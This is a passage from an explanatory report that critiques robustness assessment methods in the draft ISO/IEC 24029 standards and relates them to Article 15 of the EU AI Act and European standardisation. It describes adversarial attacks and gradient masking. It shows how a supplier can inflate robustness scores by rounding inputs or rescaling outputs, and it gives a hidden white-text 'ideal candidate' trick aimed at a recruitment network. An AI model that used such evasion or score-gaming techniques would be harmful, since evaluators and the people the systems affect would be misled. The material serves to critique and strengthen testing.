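| 4 steps of 255 | 97.5% | 31.2% |
| 8 steps of 255 | 99.5% | 33.4% |

A change of 8 steps is hard for a person to notice, but it severely degrades the ordinary network's performance. The other network does much better under this change, but it makes almost three times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the ordinary network. Those mistakes account for more than half of its 33.4% failure rate, so a tester who reports only the draft's measure mixes accuracy with robustness.

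It is also odd that the trained network loses only 2.2 more points when the permitted change is doubled. The network may really be that robust, or PGD may have missed adversarial examples that a stronger search would have found. The measure can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### When an attack fails

A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable, but Tit and colleagues point out that a failed attack doesn't show whether the network is robust. The measured misclassification rate is therefore a minimum, and the true rate could be as high as 100%.

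One common reason an attack fails is gradient masking, where the network is vulnerable but its gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. Suppose a developer rounds both readings of the two-input network to one decimal place before the network processes them. A tiny change in a reading now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged. At $e = 0.7$ the tester would report no misclassification. But the network still returns B at (1, −0.1) and at about 11% of random points in the square, which is more than before the rounding.

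Researchers have repeatedly mistaken this effect for robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. They built attacks that worked around each cause, for example by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more published defences, although the developers had tried to test each one against attacks tailored to it.

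A blog summary of *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018) lists some warning signs. One is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack doesn't, as in the rounding example. Another is that allowing a larger change doesn't lead to more successes. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change. Any attack should then succeed every time, because it could replace the picture with one of another class, so a failure means the attack is too weak. These checks take little effort and would be a useful addition to the draft.

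Researchers also responded by standardising the attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masking them does not stop it. An input counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining them helps because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different inputs. If two attacks each fool a network on 40 of 100 pictures, and only 25 of those pictures are the same, together they fool it on 55. AutoAttack fixes all settings in advance, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size, by mistake or on purpose.

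RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 models. For each model, it shows the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known value, which may be lower if someone has found a stronger attack on that model. The lower figure is more useful to a buyer, but it can still fall when someone publishes a better attack.

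ISO/IEC doesn't require a combination of attacks, a minimum number of steps or a check for masked gradients. Under the draft, a supplier could run the fast gradient sign method once, on a network that rounds its inputs, and report an excellent result. A single failed attack by the supplier is hardly any evidence that a network is robust, whereas years of failed attacks by rival researchers are some evidence.

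### Scores based on slope

Since an attack only shows how large a change is sufficient for a failure, a buyer might prefer a distance within which no failure can occur. One way to obtain it uses the steepest slope of the margin near the input, known as the local Lipschitz constant. If the margin is $g$ and it can fall by at most $L$ for each unit of change, it cannot reach zero within a distance of

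$$\frac{g}{L}.$$

For the two-input network, the margin is 1.2. If both readings can move by a small amount, the margin falls by at most twice that amount, so $L$ is 2 and the distance is 1.2/2 = 0.6. The bound is exact here. For a large network, nobody can calculate $L$ exactly, so it has to be estimated.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed such an estimate, called CLEVER. They sample 1,024 points near the input, record the steepest slope and repeat this 500 times. From these 500 maxima, they estimate the highest slope that could occur, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and heatwaves. The draft describes this procedure under "Assessment through separability metrics", but cites a different paper there, about how well a network separates classes. The drafters may have confused the two.

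An attack can show that a score is too high. If the attack succeeds at a distance smaller than the score, the score overstates the safe distance. Weng and colleagues found such errors on at most 4% of photographs for ResNet-50 and a smaller network. For Inception-v3, they found them on up to 25%, though those scores were usually only slightly too high. The attacks may have missed other errors.

Within months, Goodfellow (2018) objected to the method in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. His main point was that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example is a network that first rounds its inputs. Every sampled slope is then zero, so the score is as high as it can be, although the network is as easy to fool as before. Rounding creates jumps, and the method strictly applies only to functions without them, but he showed that replacing the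 jumps with very steep ramps causes the same problem, because random samples rarely land on the ramps. Computers also round numbers, which can turn small gradients into zero without warning the user.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied the same year, in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), that they had intended the score for designers with full access to the network, who know about the rounding and can calculate the slope as if it weren't there. They did this for a 121-layer photograph classifier. Its average score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with coarser colours and to 0.278 with image compression, so neither step made the network look more robust than it was.

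That deals with rounding the tester knows about, a case where Goodfellow had already allowed that the score might be reasonable. It doesn't help when a gradient vanishes for a reason nobody has noticed, and it doesn't turn the estimate into a guarantee. The same reply contains a second version of the score that also accounts for how the margin curves. For individual pictures, the higher score exceeded the lower by 44% to 77% on average. Both are supposed to estimate a safe distance for the same network and picture, so a threshold for either would be fairly arbitrary.

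ISO/IEC recommends using such scores to compare networks and not on their own as an absolute assessment. This is sensible, but the ranking can be wrong as well. Goodfellow's rounded network would rank above the identical network without rounding. Even without such tricks, the score and the attacks may disagree, as in the original results for four classifiers of handwritten digits:

| Network | Average distance at which an attack succeeded | Average CLEVER score |
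|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, with a defence called distillation | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Seven layers | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Seven layers, with a capped ReLU | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| One hidden layer | 1.11 | 0.82 |

The plain seven-layer network ranks second by the attack and last by the score. The true distances lie between an attack's result and a valid lower bound, so these figures don't show which ranking is right.

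### Curvature

The draft's other score for comparing networks depends on the assumption that real data lie on or near a smooth surface in the space of all possible inputs. For example, photographs taken by a camera circling a car form a closed curve in the space of all possible images. A network maps this surface to a surface of outputs. ISO/IEC argues that the network is more robust if the output surface is simpler, for instance less curved.

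The draft's source is work by Bilgin and Sekmen, who tried their curvature measure on several networks with CIFAR-10. The measure is easy to compute because it uses only the training data, without test data or adversarial examples. But low curvature does not prove that a network is robust, because a straight line has no curvature however steep it is. If a network's margin is $1000x - 999$, it is 1 at $x = 1$, and lowering $x$ by a thousandth brings it to zero. The slope score would detect this problem.

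Some evidence connects low curvature to robustness. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* reports that networks trained to have low curvature were more robust to adversarial examples than standard ones, without a loss of accuracy. But the method also restricts slopes in part of the network, so lower curvature may not explain all of the improvement. Sun (2026), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, found a statistical connection between robustness and the curvature of the border between classes across a wide range of classifiers. Tan, Sia and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature*, use "curvature" for a property of graphs. These are different quantities, so a supplier who claims "low curvature" would have to specify which one.

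### Confidence as a sign of robustness

Finally, ISO/IEC suggests judging robustness by how certain the network is. One measure is Shannon entropy, which for two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 bit when the two classes are equally likely and 0 when the network is certain. According to the draft, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness.

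A developer can lower the entropy without removing any counterexample. Suppose the two-input network converts its margin $m$ into a probability for class A with the usual formula, $1/(1 + \exp(-m))$. At (1, 0.6) the probability is 77% and the entropy is 0.78 bits. If the developer multiplies the margin by 100, the entropy falls almost to zero. Every input keeps its class, so every counterexample remains. Only the probabilities change, and the network now returns the wrong class at (1, −0.1) with near certainty.

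Real networks also make confident mistakes. In 2014, Goodfellow and two co-authors altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice. An image classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, so the wrong answer looks more robust when judged by entropy.

The other measure uses dropout, which means switching off randomly chosen elements of the network. The tester runs the same input many times with different elements off, and the draft treats a network as robust if its predictions vary little for most inputs. This tests what happens when the network changes, while the input stays the same. Suppose each of the two ReLUs in the small network is off half the time:

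| Input | Margin with both on, only the first on, only the second on, both off | Standard deviation | Change needed to reach class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6) | 12, 16, −4, 0 | 8.2 | 6 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.02, 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second input appears far more stable by this measure, although a change of 0.01 can change its class. The variance mainly reflects the size of the numbers inside the network.

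Both measures can still be useful in operation, for example to decide when a speech recogniser should hand over to a person. The draft offers no way to use them for a pass-or-fail decision. Its only rule under this heading compares a violation probability with a critical probability, and neither entropy nor dropout variance is a violation probability.

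## Article 15 of the EU AI Act: from assessment method to legal requirement

ISO/IEC 24029 is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These are systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, school grading and the ranking of emergency calls. Annex I lists products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex I also lists aircraft and cars, but Article 15 applies to them only indirectly, through their own safety laws.

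### What the article requires

Suppose a firm sells a system that transcribes emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 15*, it has five duties:

- The system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle.
- The firm must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.
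- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Backup systems can contribute to this.
- If the system keeps learning after its sale, the firm must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops).
- The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance.

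The article sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties. It leaves measurement to future benchmarks and methods, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, is supposed to encourage.

It is also unclear whether the system has performed "consistently" if it ranks 95% of calls correctly at launch but 91% two years later because callers have new phones and new slang. The article combines two standards of effort. An "appropriate" level suggests that at some point the firm has done enough, whereas "as resilient as possible" suggests that it should continue as long as it can improve the system.

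In practice, a firm also has to balance the duties against each other. For instance, adversarial training can make a network harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a checklist for such conflicts, which includes the question of whether computing costs or the Act's other requirements limit the system's robustness.

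The duty on feedback loops is hard to check with a test of one finished network. Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified people from groups A and B apply, and a recruitment network's shortlist is 55% A and 45% B. The firm then retrains the network on its own shortlists, and each retraining again multiplies the odds in favour of A by 11/9. After four retrainings, 73% of the shortlist comes from group A, but a tester who examined only the first version would have seen 55%. The draft of Part 3 requires tests on both the old and the new data for networks that keep learning, but these tests can only detect the drift, and the firm still has to break the loop.

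*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates the article into checks that include stress tests with extreme loads, monitoring for changes in the data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a realistic copy of the system. For the emergency service, they might cut the connection to the speech recogniser and see whether calls still reach a person. ISO/IEC 24029 offers little help with that test because the fault lies outside the neural network.

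*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains yes-or-no items. One is whether the firm has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions, so a firm could truthfully answer yes even if the tests went badly.

### Two legal terms for one technical term

SC 42 uses "robustness" to mean maintaining performance under any circumstances, including attacks, whereas the Act divides these circumstances by cause. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering unintentional causes and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate attacks.

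For the emergency service, a bad phone line is thus a matter of robustness, while a faint sound that someone adds to a call to lower its ranking is a matter of cybersecurity. The draft of Part 3 treats both as in-domain robustness. A firm that follows the draft can use its results for both paragraphs, but it first has to separate the results for noise from those for attacks. A single score that combines them would be of little use in the legal file.

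The legal terms also cover matters that SC 42's definition of robustness leaves out. Cybersecurity in the Act includes confidentiality attacks, such as extracting private training data, which may not affect the network's performance at all. Robustness in the Act can come from a backup that takes over after a failure, whereas SC 42 would classify quick recovery as resilience.

Some cases fit neither paragraph well. A job applicant might hide the words "ideal candidate" in white type in a CV to deceive the recruitment network. The trick is deliberate, so it is hardly an error or fault. But the firm invited the application, so a lawyer could dispute whether the applicant is an "unauthorised third party". A sensible firm would test for the trick under both paragraphs.

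Legal writers do not all use the terms in the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to get around its safeguards. That passage covers only adversarial robustness, so an engineer who took it as a full definition would test for attacks and overlook problems that nobody causes on purpose, such as a bad phone line.

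### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A firm can demonstrate compliance with Article 15 in any way that convinces the authorities. The easiest way is to follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has assessed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity. This means the authorities assume that the system complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows that it doesn't.

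The Commission sent its request, M/593, to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and they accepted it. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission's representatives only observe and advise during the drafting, and the Commission checks the result against the request afterwards. The Commission later revised the request to fit the final Act.

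The request covers ten subjects, with accuracy and robustness listed separately. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including test procedures. A standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on choosing among them.

For most of the uses in Annex III, the firm carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the standard may be the only independent influence on how it tests its system before the sale. Article 13 requires the instructions for use, which buyers receive afterwards, to state the level of robustness for which the firm tested the system.

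### The 24029 series in Europe

The European Commission prefers European standards to rely on international ones. According to its *General FAQ*, new standards are needed only where the international ones do not fit the Act. ISO/IEC 24029 was therefore an obvious candidate for robustness, but so far Europe has adopted only Part 1.

CEN approved that part on 17 December 2023 and published it three days later without changing the ISO/IEC text. It is a technical report with no requirements, so it cannot give a presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. A firm can use it to choose methods, but no authority has to accept the choice.

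Part 2 does contain requirements, and SC 42 wrote it jointly with JTC 21. BSI circulated the 2022 draft as a future "BS EN ISO/IEC" standard, a label for texts that are meant to become European standards too. But the last dated step for the European version is a review that closed on 10 January 2023, and Tamponi and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Europe had still not adopted it. Even after adoption, the standard would give a presumption of conformity only once the Commission published its reference. A proof is also not feasible for a large speech recogniser, so the firm with the emergency service would still need another way to show compliance.

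The series helps with some of the duties in Article 15 more than with others:

| Duty | Help from ISO/IEC 24029 | What the firm still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent performance | The draft of Part 3 covers the lifecycle from inception to retirement | A limit for how far performance may change over the years |
| Declared accuracy | Part 1 lists some twenty measures | A reason for choosing one |
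| Resilience to errors and faults | Performance drops, failure rates and, for small networks, proofs | Tests of the rest of the system, and backups |
| Feedback loops | Tests on old and new data | A way to keep biased outputs out of the training data |
| Resistance to attacks | Searches for adversarial examples | Protection against theft and against tampering with the training data |

There is little evidence of how people use Part 2 in practice. The best documented case is GuardAI, an EU-funded project on safety-critical AI that runs on local devices. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project collected 886 standards and drafts from five committees and narrowed the published ones to 28. The project then chose Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 for detailed study and presented them at a seminar for its members. This choice suggests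 that engineers find the series relevant, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it to assess a product.

Certifiers also advertise the series. Nemko, which tests and certifies products, claims in its marketing that Part 1 promotes transparency in robustness assessments and emphasises continuous monitoring. Nobody can certify that a network meets Part 1, because it sets no requirements, but a consultant can use it to plan tests.

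### What the Joint Research Centre found

Staff at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, have assessed several times how well international standards serve the Act. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. Plans already existed for European standards to fill many of the gaps.

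A later JRC assessment, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (October 2024), gives its writers' views, not necessarily the Commission's. It is fairly positive about robustness, saying that ISO/IEC standards had started to cover techniques for certain types of AI system and that European standards could build on them. The brief does not name ISO/IEC 24029, but this description fits it well.

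Its main criticism concerns whose interests the standards protect. ISO/IEC documents on AI tend to deal with risks to the organisation that uses a system, while the Act is meant to protect individuals. This difference can change the result of a robustness test. Suppose the emergency service sets a maximum drop of 5 points for noisy lines. Accuracy falls by 1 point for most callers but by 11 points for the 10% with a strong accent, so the overall drop is

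$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 11 = 2 \text{ points.}$$

The system passes, and the organisation may be satisfied, but a caller with a strong accent has good reason not to be. To protect individuals, a standard would have to require the organisation to measure the drop in performance separately for the groups that could suffer most.

The JRC also found that existing international standards did not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The Commission's request excludes the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, but a high-risk system that contains such a model still has to meet Article 15. If the emergency service used a large language model to rank its transcripts, the firm would face all the problems of testing free text.

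Finally, the JRC wants European standards to state how a firm should choose its robustness measures and under what conditions it should test. It accepts that no standard can list every technique or prescribe how to measure robustness for every system.

### Should a standard set numerical thresholds?

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for stating objectives without metrics or acceptable limits. They argue that if the standards are equally general, firms will fill the gaps with arbitrary choices, and compliance may be superficial. They cite the checklist for assessing harmonised standards, under which a standard's mandatory parts must leave no room for arbitrary choices.

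Suppose two suppliers, X and Y, offer systems for ranking emergency calls. On clear lines, both systems miss 2% of life-threatening calls. On noisy lines, X's misses 4% and Y's misses 9%. X has set itself a limit of 1 percentage point for the increase, and Y has set a limit of 8. If a standard only requires each supplier to meet its own limit, X fails and Y passes, even though Y's system misses more than twice as many life-threatening calls on noisy lines. Under the draft of Part 3, Y would have to justify its 8-point limit in writing, but the draft gives no rule for rejecting a poor justification.

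Others argue instead that the right limit depends on the application. The JRC doubts that standards can prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and wants standards to ensure that firms can show their own choices are appropriate. Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, similarly argues that the provider's risk management determines what counts as "effective" human oversight or "appropriate" data, with standards as guidance. The recruitment checklist also supplies no indicators or thresholds for an appropriate level of cybersecurity and leaves the firm to identify them.

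A universal limit would work badly. A limit of 3 points would pass X and fail Y, which seems right, but it would still allow 300 additional missed emergencies in every 10,000. The same limit could be needlessly strict for a program that reads scanned CVs and asks applicants to retype whatever it cannot read.

Neither side asks for one number for all systems. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards, more detailed ones for each field, and a public collection of good practice that firms can add to. They also cite an analysis by Soler Garrido and colleagues that calls for guidance on setting acceptable thresholds according to the context and the risks. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether the firm or the people who write a standard for its field should choose the number.

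For emergency calls, the second option is better because a supplier benefits from a lenient limit while callers bear the risk. A standard for the field could base the limit on the harm. If society tolerates at most 50 additional misses in 10,000 life-threatening calls on noisy lines, the limit is 50/10,000, or 0.5 percentage points, and both X and Y fail.

A strict limit also requires more recordings than most firms have. Even if a system missed 2% of life-threatening calls on both kinds of line, the tester would need about 6,000 such calls from each kind before the 95% interval for the increase in the miss rate stayed below 0.5 percentage points.

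A general standard could set some rules that hardly depend on the application, such as requiring 95% confidence for every claim and requiring the firm to set its limit before it sees the test results. These rules would close two gaps in the draft of Part 3, but neither would have made Y choose a better limit.

### The European standard on robustness

JTC 21 is writing its own standard on trustworthy AI, the AI trustworthiness framework. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the committee declined to develop its standards on trustworthiness and risk management jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context". The framework responds to five items in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

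Robustness has moved within the framework, which makes its progress hard to follow. It was originally in Part 2, prEN 18229-2, together with accuracy ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). ISS (2025) records that a comment period on this version closed on 6 January 2026. The German listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" but gives an abstract about transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, titles Part 2 "Transparency".

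JTC 21 has evidently split the old draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as a separate Part 5, prEN 18229-5, and accuracy as Part 4. According to DIN, both parts began on 4 August 2026. DIN lists no draft of Part 5 yet, so it is too early to tell whether that part will contain thresholds.

The framework is meant for any organisation that puts an AI system on the market, so unlike ISO/IEC 24029, it also has to suit systems without a neural network, such as a decision tree that sorts loan applications. According to BSI, the framework aims to set high-level requirements that apply across sectors, with references to ISO/IEC documents where relevant and possible.

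Such a reference is the most likely way for ISO/IEC 24029 to gain legal weight. If Part 5 made the methods in the international Part 2 or Part 3 mandatory for certain networks, a firm would have to follow them to benefit from the presumption of conformity. The methods would remain optional if Part 5 only listed them as further reading. Part 3 also has to be published first, and its rules on attacks may be less useful here because the European committee covers attacks in another standard.

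That standard is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, which covers adversarial examples, poisoned training data and confidentiality attacks. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves a given security goal. This does not settle the dispute over thresholds, because an objective criterion need not be numerical and could instead require a particular test.

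### The timetable

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. CEN and CENELEC missed their 30 April 2025 deadline for the standards and later expected to finish in early 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to delay Article 15 by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for the products in Annex I, to 2 August 2028.

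The European standards have reached very different stages:

| Subject | Draft | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | prEN 18286 | Enquiry draft of October 2025 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft of June 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun in August 2026 |
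| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun in August 2026 |

The ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar from JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen, with strict time limits for dealing with comments. These limits may help, but the calendar predates the separate robustness project, which is far from finished. The cybersecurity project began in November 2024, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date, so it will take about 26 months if it stays on schedule. At that pace, a project begun in August 2026 would finish in October 2028, after both legal deadlines. If one counts from September 2025, when DIN's record of the combined draft begins, the standard would be ready in November 2027, a few weeks before the first deadline. Both estimates rest on one precedent, and the Commission would still have to assess the text and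 publish the reference.

Article 15 applies on its due date even if the standard is not ready. The Commission can then adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. Without these specifications, a firm would have to defend its own choice of tests and thresholds. ISO/IEC 24029 could support that defence, but the authorities would be free to reject it.
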